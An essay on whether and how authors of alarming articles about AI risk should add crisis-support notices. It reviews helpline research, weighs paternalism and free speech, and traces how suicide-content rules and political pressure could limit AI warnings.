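Social media users often notice offers of support but don't think the offers are meant for them. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 78% had seen a notice directing them to support, but 53% felt the services were not relevant to them and only 34% had contacted one. A notice under an article about AI may do worse, because most people who finish the article are not in crisis. Platforms, by contrast, tend to show their notices to people who have just searched for or posted something about a crisis.

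The wording of a support message affects who responds. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) placed advertisements for a support website above Australian search results. People who searched for phrases such as "feeling so alone" clicked on 5.1% of the advertisements that didn't mention suicide and 2.8% of those that did. People who searched for help with suicidal thoughts clicked more often when the advertisement mentioned suicide. The two versions ran five months apart, so something other than the wording may explain these differences. Across both versions, 4.7% of showings led to a click and 1.1% led to an action that the researchers counted as positive, which could be as little as spending two minutes on the website.

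Search engines also show crisis numbers above their results. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At the time, Google showed these notices in all four places and Bing showed them only in the first two. The notices made no detectable difference to whether people later searched for suicide methods or for help, but search records can't show whether anyone called a helpline. People did search for help slightly more often after seeing results with a larger share of prevention pages, so the results themselves may matter more than the notice.

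The test closest to an author's situation used news articles. In *Media reporting on suicide*, Williams and Witte randomly assigned people to read one of three articles to find out whether adding sources of help and information about suicide would protect readers. Reading about a suicide had almost no effect, with or without these additions, so there was little harm for them to prevent. The trial therefore doesn't show that sources of help are useless.

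Some researchers have tried to persuade people to use the services they are shown. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little was known about whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically. They ran a randomised test of an alternative, a short exercise built into social media. Robert Morris, a member of the team, had already worked on a similar trial with Jaroszewski and Nock. That trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, studied users of Koko, a peer-support app that Morris co-founded.

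Koko's software and moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of services. It also asked about half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the list. Only 22% answered "very likely". The others could pick a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply. More than half just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. The reply to people worried about the police, for example, said that calls lead to an emergency visit in fewer than 1% of cases.

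The app followed up, typically about 11 hours later, and fewer than half of the participants answered. Among those who did, 49% of the group offered replies reported using a crisis service, compared with 40% of the others. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used one lowers the figures to 21% and 16%. That difference is still worthwhile for a few sentences of text. An author could get some of the same benefit by linking to a page that explains what happens when somebody calls.

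### A hit song about calling for help

In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song named after the telephone number of the national crisis line. It is about someone in despair who calls the line, and in the video the call starts their recovery. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255”*, studied the 34 days when the song received the most public attention, which followed its release and Logic's performances at two televised award ceremonies. During those days the line received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%.

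The rise in calls is much more certain than the fall in deaths. The interval for deaths runs from 36 to 453 fewer, and none of the three events showed a clear fall when the researchers examined each separately. When they added two smaller peaks in attention, the fall in deaths was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in calls still was. They had decided in advance to combine the three main events, so they probably didn't choose that combination because it gave the best result. Nobody knows whether the people who called had heard the song. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* describes the study as well designed but unable to establish causality.

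Calls to the line usually jump after bad news, such as a celebrity's suicide, so a rise can mean that more people are in distress. The song is encouraging because calls rose without any sign that deaths did too. But it reached number three in the American charts and told the story of someone getting help, while a helpline number printed under an essay on extinction has neither that audience nor a story. A closer equivalent to the song would be an article about a person who was terrified of AI, asked for help and found it useful.

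The song also shows how quickly a notice can go out of date. SPRC notes that 988 became the line's new number in July 2022, so an author who copies a notice from an earlier article may give readers the old, longer number.

### Whether somebody answers and whether it helps

Most, but not all, people who call a crisis line reach somebody. *Utilization and Operational Performance*, a study of Nevada's calls to the 988 line in 2025, reports that centres in the state answered about 73% to 89% of the calls routed to them, depending on the month. Between 10% and 12% of callers gave up before anyone answered. Nevada may not be typical of the country.

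Callers who get through to a crisis line tend to feel better afterward. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicide-related thoughts and behaviours*, a review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, from countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon, and all nine reported less suicidal distress after the call. However, the studies measured distress in different ways, and people tend to call at their worst moments, when some would have improved anyway.

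Text services get more mixed reactions. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts complained that the conversations felt scripted and that counsellors offered resources too quickly. Someone who texts about AI and gets a standard list of breathing exercises might feel the same way. A conversation may also end with another referral, and Au, Jan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Young People’s Perceptions of Signposting in a Digital Mental Health Helpline* that young people often choose not to follow referrals.

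### What suits someone who is afraid of AI

Crisis lines suit readers who are in danger, but most frightened readers are not. Sending all of them to a crisis line could discourage some from seeking any help, so it makes sense to offer more than one kind of support.

The table matches common situations with support that might suit them. These matches are judgements, since the trials described above did not study people who fear AI.

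| The reader's situation | Support that may suit them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about suicide, or unable to stay safe | A crisis line or emergency services | They may fear the police, or think their problem is too strange to mention |
| Losing sleep, work or relationships to the fear | A doctor or therapist | Cost, waiting lists, or a therapist who dismisses the subject |
| Coping, but with nobody to talk to | Friends, family or a peer group | A group that discusses AI risk all day may supply more bleak forecasts |
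| Unable to stop looking up forecasts | Less AI news, perhaps at a fixed time of day | Willpower may not be enough if the checking has become compulsive |
| Well, but feeling useless | A way to contribute, such as writing to a representative | They may come to feel responsible for the outcome |

These situations overlap. The content writer who compared experts' forecasts to diagnoses from 30 doctors was searching constantly, felt useless and had no one to talk to. More facts about AI probably wouldn't have solved all these problems, and advice to start campaigning might have made them worse.

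A therapist can help someone sleep without knowing how likely extinction is. But it helps if the therapist has at least heard of AI risk, because a client who has to spend the first two sessions proving that the fear isn't absurd may not come back. Some of the therapists who have spoken to the press about AI anxiety have clearly heard of it.

### Resources made for people afraid of AI

The fullest collection of resources for people with this fear is on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for many years. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) gathered essays on living with the prospect of catastrophe and practices such as meditation and deliberate grieving. It also listed eight therapists, a dozen coaches and several organisations, including one that had just finished piloting a peer-support programme.

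Some of the essays suit a reader who is worried but safe. One argues that AI is an emergency, but that people can't deal with it by exhausting themselves. Another tells readers to step back from the discussion altogether if they are frightened and can't change anything by rushing around. Two posts on how to be "okay" suggest that people judge themselves by whether they did their best with what they had, since they can't control the outcome.

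The collection's latest edition is from April 2023, so its information on prices and availability was more than three and a half years old by December 2026. Even when that edition came out, one therapist was fully booked, one coach was on indefinite leave and another's free sessions depended on funding. A forum post from August 2026 about mental health among people working on AI safety still links to the collection. Authors should check a service's own website before recommending it.

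The post doesn't mention any review by a clinician. Scammell and DivineMango found most of the therapists and coaches through a directory for effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and screened them for familiarity with AI alignment. That familiarity is useful, but it doesn't show whether they are good at treating anxiety. Scammell and DivineMango do say that their list can't replace professional help, that these discussions can worsen existing conditions, and that people with serious problems should see a therapist rather than a coach.

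A clinician would probably have questioned some of the guide's contents. One section covers "Dark Arts", which include deliberately believing untrue things to feel better or work harder, though the compilers don't recommend these for everyone. Another recommends writing on "heroic responsibility", roughly the idea that everything that happens is yours to fix. One commenter took this idea seriously and came to believe they might be personally responsible for the destruction of the world. The commenter said that people in that state see themselves as evil or even partly demonic, and thought the advice didn't belong in a guide to good mental health.

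Others found the collection helpful, including one reader who had been feeling a deep, low-level anxiety. Another commenter suggested organising it by problem, so that each reader could find two posts about their particular feeling and the reason for it. This would help newcomers, who now have to choose among dozens of links, many written for people who already work on AI.

The Jed Foundation's advice on feeling hopeless about the world isn't about AI, but it comes from a mental health organisation and is easier for a newcomer to use than the LessWrong collection. Until a clinician reviews more specific advice, an author writing for the public would do better to link to general advice like this and keep the collection for readers who already know the forum.

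### When a reader takes the fear to a chatbot

Some distressed readers will go to an AI system first. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The users turned to chatbots because they couldn't get professional help or were afraid of burdening others. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

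The experts considered contact with another person essential in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues therefore want chatbots to act as a bridge by making the user more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, and reducing any intention to do harm. Their research covered crises in general, not fear of AI.

A chatbot can appeal to someone who is frightened of AI because it is available at three in the morning and won't laugh at the subject, as friends might. But the user can keep asking it for the chance of extinction, just as the content writer kept looking up forecasts, and may get a slightly different answer each time. A good reply would explain that experts disagree, ask whether the person is safe, and help them work out whom they could talk to. It shouldn't promise that everything will be fine, particularly since the user may distrust reassurance about AI from an AI company's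 product.

Readers with that distrust may want to know whether a crisis line uses AI too. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automation. Some services, such as Trans Lifeline, promise that people provide all their support. Crisis Text Line uses AI to identify the most urgent messages and to train volunteers, but human counsellors handle every conversation. However, volunteers there told Neville that they sometimes used ChatGPT to check their writing or look for advice, and one pasted in parts of real conversations. If a service promises that a person will reply, an author can tell readers so, but shouldn't guarantee that no AI is involved.

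### A notice that neither insults readers nor excuses the author

Readers could take a crisis number under an argument as a hint that anyone who believes the argument is ill. Newspapers print helplines under reports of floods and violent crime without implying that the events are imaginary, but their reporters aren't trying to persuade readers of a disputed conclusion. An author can avoid implying this by writing about how readers feel rather than what they believe, and by including readers who disagree with the article. The results of the search advertisements suggest that general wording should come first, because it drew more of the people who were distressed but hadn't mentioned suicide. An explicit sentence about suicide should follow, because people looking for help with suicidal thoughts responded better to that.

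Another objection is that a notice lets authors feel they have done their duty, so they take less care over the article. They have little reason to feel that way, since most people who see a notice don't act on it. Readers can also tell when a notice was added without thought. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes interviews with 15 users of online mental health programmes, 11 of whom had received emergency numbers. One had used the numbers on bad nights and was grateful for them. Another called them "almost like a boilerplate". Users who liked their programme generally liked the referral, while those frustrated by the programme found the referral insincere. Similarly, a notice probably can't make up for an article that readers find callous. Authors who wouldn't be willing to publish an article without the notice should rewrite the article.

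The following notice is for an American publication:

> This is a frightening subject, whether or not you agree with the article. If you can't stop thinking about it, it may help to take a break from AI news and talk to someone you trust. If it is affecting your sleep, work or relationships, a doctor or therapist may be able to help, and you don't have to settle the argument about AI first. If you are thinking about suicide or don't feel safe, you can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, or contact your local crisis line or emergency number elsewhere. We last checked these details in December 2026.

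This notice makes no claim about the forecast, so an author who expects extinction could publish it as honestly as one who doesn't. The crisis number has its own paragraph so that someone who needs it can find it quickly. By including the date, the publisher commits to checking the details again. Ways to contribute belong in the article, where the author has room to explain whether they are likely to work.

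The notice could go at the end, with a short link to it at the top for readers who stop halfway. A publisher with a large audience could show the full notice to a random half of its readers and only the helpline number to the rest, then compare how many people use each. This would show which wording gets more people to look for help, but not whether they find it.

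## Is it paternalistic to protect readers from frightening forecasts?

An author who wants to spare readers distress might add a support notice or a content warning, soften a forecast, or leave it out. A critic could call any of these paternalistic, since most readers are adults who never asked for protection. Whether that is fair depends mainly on how much the act interferes with readers' choices, which varies a lot among the four.

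### What makes an act paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will make the other person better off or promote that person's interests or values.

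One of Dworkin's examples is a doctor who falsely tells a patient that he doesn't have a fatal disease. The doctor lies to keep the patient from becoming depressed, not to steer any particular decision. An author who understates a forecast to protect readers' mood is doing something similar.

An act can be paternalistic and still be justified. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop adults from taking a risk they fully understand. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and can't understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage, then let him decide. Joel Feinberg's version allows people to offer information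 or point out a mistake in someone's reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice that follows.

### Support notices, warnings, softening and withholding

| What the author does | Does it interfere with the reader's choice? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a support notice | No. The reader can ignore it | No |
| Adds a content warning | No. The reader can still read everything | No |
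| Softens a claim | Only if the reader ends up with a false idea of what the author believes | Yes, if the author misleads readers for their own good |
| Withholds a claim | Only if the reader was entitled to it | Sometimes |

Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. By the same reasoning, notices and content warnings may be useless or irritating, but they do not interfere with readers' liberty or autonomy.

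Some philosophers instead define an act as paternalistic if it expresses the idea that one person knows better than another. A crisis number under an essay could then count as paternalistic if it implied that readers couldn't cope. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* argues against this definition because it would make secret paternalism impossible and would let a government make a policy unobjectionable just by presenting it more tactfully. These objections seem right, because readers have more to complain about when an author secretly misleads them for their own good than when they see an unwanted phone number.

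Softening a forecast is harder to classify because the same edit can have different motives. An author who deletes a false "It's over" is only correcting an error. Changing "70%" to "a small risk" is paternalistic if the author does it to keep readers calm. Making that change to please a funder is still misleading, but it isn't paternalistic because it isn't for the reader's sake.

An author can also soften a claim without stating anything false. Dworkin notes that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. An author who gives only the chance of survival, hoping that readers will feel better and not work out the chance of death, exploits this weakness. Giving both figures avoids the problem. Authors can also explain why they chose a particular presentation. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a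 default option influenced people just as much after they learned that it had been chosen to influence them.

Withholding information interferes with people only if they have a right to it. A blogger who decides not to publish an essay on extinction hasn't wronged strangers who never knew about it. But suppose a government asks a scientist to report on the risks of AI, and the scientist leaves out the chance of extinction because it would upset the public. People could reasonably expect the report to include that figure. A scientist unwilling to give an estimate can openly decline, which at least lets people look elsewhere.

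### Whether adults have a right to hear bad news

A forecast of extinction can affect how people plan their lives, so adults can object to anyone else deciding whether they are strong enough to hear it. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle that society may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect others, never for the adult's own good.

Arneson separates two arguments for principles like this. The first is that allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good. An author who hides a forecast, for example, doesn't know which readers would have been upset for an evening and which would have changed careers. The second is that paternalism violates a right to autonomy, whatever its results. On this view, the patient whom the doctor deceived has grounds for complaint even if the lie made his last months happier.

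In 1972, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known version of the autonomy argument, based on the autonomy of audiences rather than speakers. He argued that a government can't justify restricting speech on the grounds that it would lead people to form false beliefs, because the government must treat people as responsible for their own beliefs. This would rule out suppressing an AI warning on the grounds that readers might wrongly believe it. The argument applies less clearly to distress, because a true forecast can also distress readers.

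Scanlon later changed his mind. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, calls the appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". It would seem to forbid laws against false advertising, for example. People also use "autonomy" to mean several different things, including a liberty, a capacity to make good decisions and responsibility for one's beliefs. Scanlon instead bases free expression on at least three sets of interests:

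- Speakers want to influence others and express what they value.
- Audiences want information and opinions so that they can make up their own minds.
- Everyone else benefits from living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture.

Giving a government the power to restrict political speech to prevent false beliefs would threaten these interests, while banning false advertising might not. Scanlon therefore still accepts the 1972 principle for public debate, but as a conclusion about which powers governments can safely have.

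The later account suits AI warnings better. Readers have a strong interest in both hearing forecasts and being well placed to judge them. A frank estimate with reasons serves both interests. A lurid description of everyone dying may serve neither if it makes readers too frightened to follow the argument, so an author can omit it out of respect for their judgement. Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on the 1972 paper to argue for broad tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. But even the original argument limits what governments may do to speakers and doesn't oblige an author to publish every frightening thought.

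### Whether protection makes people fragile

In *The Coddling of the American Mind*, Lukianoff and Haidt (2015), a lawyer who defends free speech at universities and a social psychologist, object on psychological grounds to protecting people from words and ideas. They complain that American universities have begun to presume that students are extraordinarily fragile, and argue that protecting students might teach them the habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. One is "emotional reasoning", or treating a feeling as proof that something is wrong. Another is "fortune-telling", or predicting that things will turn out badly and treating the prediction as an established fact, which they see in demands for trigger warnings.

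Their evidence that protection was harming students was indirect. They cited a survey in which 54% of students reported feeling overwhelming anxiety in the past year, up from 49% five years earlier, but said they didn't mean to imply simple causation.

The objection has some force against support notices. If every article about AI ended with a crisis number, some readers might conclude that ordinary worry about AI was a medical problem. But part of the argument also supports the habits borrowed from suicide prevention. CBT aims to help people see the world more accurately, and an author who writes "we are all going to die and nothing can change that" while believing the chance is 70% is doing what CBT calls fortune-telling, which means treating a feared outcome as certain. An author can remove that false certainty without treating readers as fragile.

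Kate Manne, a philosopher at Cornell University, answered Lukianoff and Haidt in The New York Times' *Why I Use Trigger Warnings*. She told WNYC Studios that a warning might be a single sentence in an email, saying the week's reading contained a graphic description of a sexual assault or of combat. According to a passage in Hot Air's *Cornell University assistant professor* (2015), the readings and discussions were compulsory, so the warnings were meant to help students prepare and manage their reactions. Manne agreed with her critics that students must learn to engage with upsetting ideas, and gave this as her main reason for using warnings. The legal blog Simple Justice quoted this reason and called it "nonsense" in *Coddling, Or Just Sensitivity To Feelz?* (2015).

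Manne compared assigning such material without warning to occasionally throwing a spider at someone with a phobia of spiders. Haidt and Lukianoff replied in a letter, which Haidt published in *Trigger Warnings Cause Non Sequiturs*. They thought assigning a reading was more like saying the word "spider", which helps people overcome the phobia. They also imagined a professor who takes students all over New York but hires a paramedic only for trips to the Bronx. The students would learn that the Bronx is dangerous, whatever the professor intended.

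Manne replied in the comments that some material can be "rationally eclipsing", meaning that it could make a student panic too much to think about it. This is a better defence than kindness, because it rests on the same value that the critics appeal to, people's ability to judge for themselves. But later experiments found that warnings neither reduced distress nor clearly improved comprehension, which weakens her case for warnings in particular. The experiments also don't prove that a one-line notice makes people fragile.

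Neither spider comparison fits AI very well. Exposure helps with a phobia because people gradually learn that the spider is harmless, but no one can learn that AI is harmless from repeated forecasts of extinction. The content writer who spent every free moment looking up forecasts seems to have become worse as a result. Her case shows that exposure doesn't always build resilience, though it doesn't show that a warning would have helped.

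### The fear that the public will panic

Officials sometimes hold back frightening news because they think the public will panic. Sociologists who study disasters, including Enrico Quarantelli and Lee Clarke, concluded that officials tend to overestimate this danger. People caught in fires, floods and earthquakes seldom stampede and often help one another. The calm reaction to "The Day After" fits this pattern. So an author has little reason to withhold a forecast for fear of panic.

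Quarantelli and Clarke mainly studied behaviour, so their research is less informative about private distress. Somebody can leave a burning building calmly but sleep badly for months. Findings about how most people behave also don't show that a vulnerable minority will be safe. And people in a disaster usually have something to do and others to do it with, which a person reading about extinction alone at night may not have. Quarantelli thought panic was most likely when people felt trapped, powerless and alone. Messages of hopelessness encourage at least the first two feelings, so this research supports telling people the truth without telling them that nothing can be done.

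### Tracing the fear to the reader's own life

Another way to protect frightened readers is to tell them that their fear isn't really about AI. Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In a LessWrong post from late 2022, he argued that people who are terrified of AI are living in a kind of illusion. The body's fight-or-flight response suits dangers that require action within minutes. If rushing around won't help, he thought, the terror must come from an older pain, which people avoid feeling by thinking about AI all the time. He recommended that they gently and repeatedly turn their attention to their bodies until they could bear the feeling. He said several times that he was not denying the danger of AI.

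Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) suggests that some very clever people may carry pain from infancy, before they had words for it, and that their forecasts of doom may be a way of crying to be held. Valentine presents this as one plausible example and admits that it would be hard to disprove.

Some readers of the first post said it described them exactly, including one who wished they had read it years earlier when they were spiralling. Others said they felt no terror but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One person who only skimmed the post felt awful and helpless, so even an attempt to relieve fear can frighten someone.

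The main objection is that Valentine diagnoses people instead of answering them. He accepts that the origin of a fear doesn't show whether the forecast is true, but he also wrote that a reader's need to hear what should be done about AI came from the addiction. A reader who disagrees can hardly win, because the disagreement becomes another symptom. The same kind of explanation could apply to people who dismiss the danger. Valentine's father thinks that people who can't face their own deaths turn ordinary problems into existential ones, but such people might just as easily refuse to believe that AI could kill them.

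As a test, Valentine proposed that if the situation still seems dire in much the same way in January 2028, but no catastrophe has happened, people should consider whether emotional work matters more than planning for AI. Someone replied that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so they too expected to be alive and well in 2028. Survival until then would therefore be consistent with both Valentine's view and those forecasts.

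The later post contains a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's childhood. Valentine says that alarm makes sense for people trapped in a burning house, but not for people in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay in an emergency state that long. People who tried would face the same danger while exhausted. So even an author who is certain that the danger is real has a reason to alarm people sparingly.

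An author could also write that some people's fear of AI has another source, describe a few signs of this, and let readers decide whether it applies to them. In Feinberg's terms, this gives people information and respects what they do with it.

### A child, an adult in crisis and a mixed audience

Suppose a nine-year-old asks a teacher whether robots are going to kill everyone. Mill thought that adults of sound mind should normally be free from paternalism, but that anyone who objects to paternalism toward children bears the burden of proof. The teacher can leave out probabilities and descriptions of how people might die, and let the parents decide how much more to say. But if the teacher promises that it will never happen, the child may stop trusting the teacher after hearing otherwise from a friend. "Some scientists worry about that and others don't, and it isn't your job to fix it" is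 true and probably enough. A 16-year-old who has read the arguments deserves a fuller answer, because the case for protection weakens as a young person becomes able to judge the arguments.

Suppose an adult who is having suicidal thoughts has chosen to read a long essay on extinction. Dworkin suggests that, since we all know we can become depressed, we might agree in advance to let others intervene briefly to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and try to help. A friend would then be justified in asking directly about suicidal thoughts, staying with the person, helping them contact a crisis service and suggesting that they read the essay later, but not in lying to them about the forecast. Being in crisis doesn't make someone incapable of understanding an argument, and once the crisis has passed, it is up to them whether to read the essay.

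The essay's author usually can't do any of this, because they don't know the person is reading. They can still include a support notice and avoid saying that nothing matters. If the reader writes to them, the author knows more and can do more, starting with asking whether the reader is safe.

The mixed online audience is the most common case and the hardest. Children, people in crisis and untroubled adults all see the same words, and the author can't separate these readers. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects. An author who understates a forecast to protect 1% of readers also misleads the other 99%, and can't justify misleading them as being for their own good.

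Whether protecting a small minority justifies a change for everyone depends partly on how much it burdens the rest. If a share p of the audience gains a benefit b each, and everyone else bears a burden c, the change does more good than harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of readers are vulnerable and that a support notice helps one in 20 of those, so p is 0.05%. The benefit to each person helped then has to be about 2,000 times the burden on each of the others. If the notice takes five seconds to read, and a second of reading is as bad as a second of distress, the notice is worthwhile if it spares each person it helps just under three hours of distress. A notice can therefore be justified even if it helps very few people.

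An understated forecast harms the majority much more than losing five seconds would, because they may base important decisions on a level of risk that the author doesn't believe in. The minority may not gain much, since they can find the frightening forecast elsewhere. People who think adults have a right to judge for themselves would reject understatement even if its benefits outweighed its harms, because they don't treat deception as one more harm to weigh.

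Writers can often protect vulnerable readers without withholding information by changing where it appears. A description of how people might die, for example, could go on a separate page with a link. Vulnerable readers are then less likely to come across it by accident, and everyone else can still read it.

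## Could these practices silence warnings about AI?

An author who chooses to cut a lurid passage from an essay on extinction loses no freedom. But the same advice would become a way to silence people if a platform hid the essay because of that passage, or a regulator fined the author. Suicide-prevention guidelines have already gone from voluntary advice to enforcement by platforms and regulators, so their history suggests what could happen to warnings about AI.

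### From an author's choice to a law

| Who decides | Example from suicide prevention | Equivalent for an AI warning | What the author can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | A blogger leaves out the method | An author deletes "It's over" | Change their mind |
| An editor | Until 2006, Norway's press code told journalists not to mention suicide, as a general rule | A newspaper bans "doom" from its headlines | Publish elsewhere |
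| A platform | In 2019, Instagram stopped recommending pictures of healed self-harm scars | A video site stops recommending forecasts of extinction | Post elsewhere, perhaps to far fewer people |
| The state | New Zealand makes it an offence to publish the method of a suicide without official permission | A regulator fines people for spreading "AI panic" | Challenge the law in court |

People disagree about where on this scale censorship begins. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *trust & safety* that only governments, or people acting at their behest, can censor protected expression. In his view, a private company that refuses to carry a post is using its own right to choose what it associates with. He was criticising the US State Department for saying it would deny visas to people who worked in content moderation or fact-checking, which it called "censorship". A federal court later found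 that the department itself was censoring.

Masnick's definition suits American law, but it leaves out reach, which matters to an author. If the few platforms that reach most of the public all demote a forecast, hardly anyone will see it, whoever made the decision. "Censorship" is clearly accurate for a law against frightening forecasts. It is also accurate when a platform removes them because an official has threatened it, a form of coercion the US Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 2024. It is not accurate for an editor who asks for a calmer headline. A large platform that suppresses forecasts on its own initiative is a harder case. "Private censorship" seems a fair description if the platform objects to the conclusion, though the author would have no constitutional claim against it.

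Demotion is easy to overlook because an author whose audience shrinks may never find out why, whereas one who receives a removal notice can appeal or complain publicly.

### What platforms did to posts about suicide

In February 2019, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm and kept milder ones out of search results and recommendations. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said the company did not remove the milder images entirely because that might stigmatise or isolate people in distress. Meta, which owns Instagram, went further in January 2024. It decided to hide from teenagers posts about someone's continuing struggle with thoughts of self-harm, even when they followed the author, though it acknowledged that such a post is an important story and can reduce stigma.

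Many of those posts would be hard to tell apart from the recovery stories that helped vulnerable people in the trials, though the two are not quite the same. A rule meant to protect teenagers could therefore hide some of the material most likely to help them. Meta's decision may still have been right for some teenagers, since a post about a struggle can also upset them. There seems to be no good estimate of how often platforms remove or hide helpful posts.

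Users invented code words to get around filters, such as "unalive" in place of "kill" or "suicide". In 2022 the journalist Taylor Lorenz described this vocabulary as "algospeak". Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied a similar change in *#thyghgapp*, after Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users switched to misspelled versions, and posts with those tags tended to contain more material about self-harm. The restriction may have driven away less committed users and left a more extreme group behind. Code words can also keep people from seeing a platform's offers of help, because a notice that appears when someone searches for "suicide" may not appear for a code word the platform doesn't yet detect.

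Software would probably do most of the filtering of AI warnings. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which Meta employees say replacing human moderators with AI is causing mistakes that could have sweeping political consequences. A filter for claims that AI will kill everyone could easily catch Gary Marcus's article, whose headline says AI won't. It could also catch a frightened person's account of getting better.

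Even an accurate filter would make many mistakes if harmful posts were rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts about AI would seriously harm a vulnerable reader, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly hid 5% of the rest would hide 90 harmful posts and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of the posts it hid would be harmless. These numbers are invented because nobody has worked out which AI warnings cause serious harm.

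### Whether existing laws could apply

Laws on suicide content mostly target people who encourage suicide or help someone carry it out. Australia bans using the internet to counsel or incite suicide, but protects public discussion that isn't intended to do so. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. An AI warning that doesn't mention suicide is well outside these laws.

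Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is broader. Platforms must protect children from content that encourages suicide, and from other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of them. Ofcom, the regulator, has applied the wider clause to content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. A post telling teenagers that they will be dead by 2030 and should give up now might conceivably qualify. A reasoned forecast shouldn't, because describing a danger is different from promoting despair. The Act also exempts articles by recognised news publishers. But a cautious platform might not distinguish forecasts from posts that promote despair, and it could use a voluntary guideline's list of hopelessness cues to decide what to hide.

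The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services seriously harm people's mental well-being. They must also assess risks to freedom of expression, and the law doesn't require them to delete lawful forecasts. Still, a platform that wanted to demote AI warnings could claim that doing so reduces a risk to mental well-being that the law requires it to assess.

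In the closest precedent, India used general broadcasting rules to warn two news channels over their coverage of the Large Hadron Collider. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have used such rules against an AI warning.

### Who complained about the fear, and who threatened the speakers

A company or government that dislikes AI warnings could say that it only wants to protect the public from distress. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on, came closest to this in 2026. In July he said that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with predictions of mass unemployment (The News International, *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*, 2026). This was before Jacob Coxon resigned, so Huang wasn't just responding to Coxon's thread. In September Huang called forecasts of catastrophe "hurtful" and argued that they could scare young people away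 from college (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

Huang might be right that some people will make bad decisions because of a forecast. But he asked forecasters to be "wiser, more mature" and more scientific, and did not ask anyone to stop them. AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel on AI also warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, so chip sellers aren't the only ones making this complaint.

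David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, attacked the speakers' motives. *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (Rozen, 2026) reports that he attributes public concern to advocacy campaigns and media coverage. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts called the reaction a possible "psyop", meaning an organised attempt to manipulate people. Such remarks may make people less willing to speak, but they are arguments that the people accused can answer.

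On 14 September, Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" to beware. Five days later, he said the government would use existing criminal and civil law to look for "BAD" actors. Between these posts, the Justice Department reminded the public that unregistered foreign agents could go to prison. Klippenstein (2026) concludes in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that the reminder was aimed at critics of AI.

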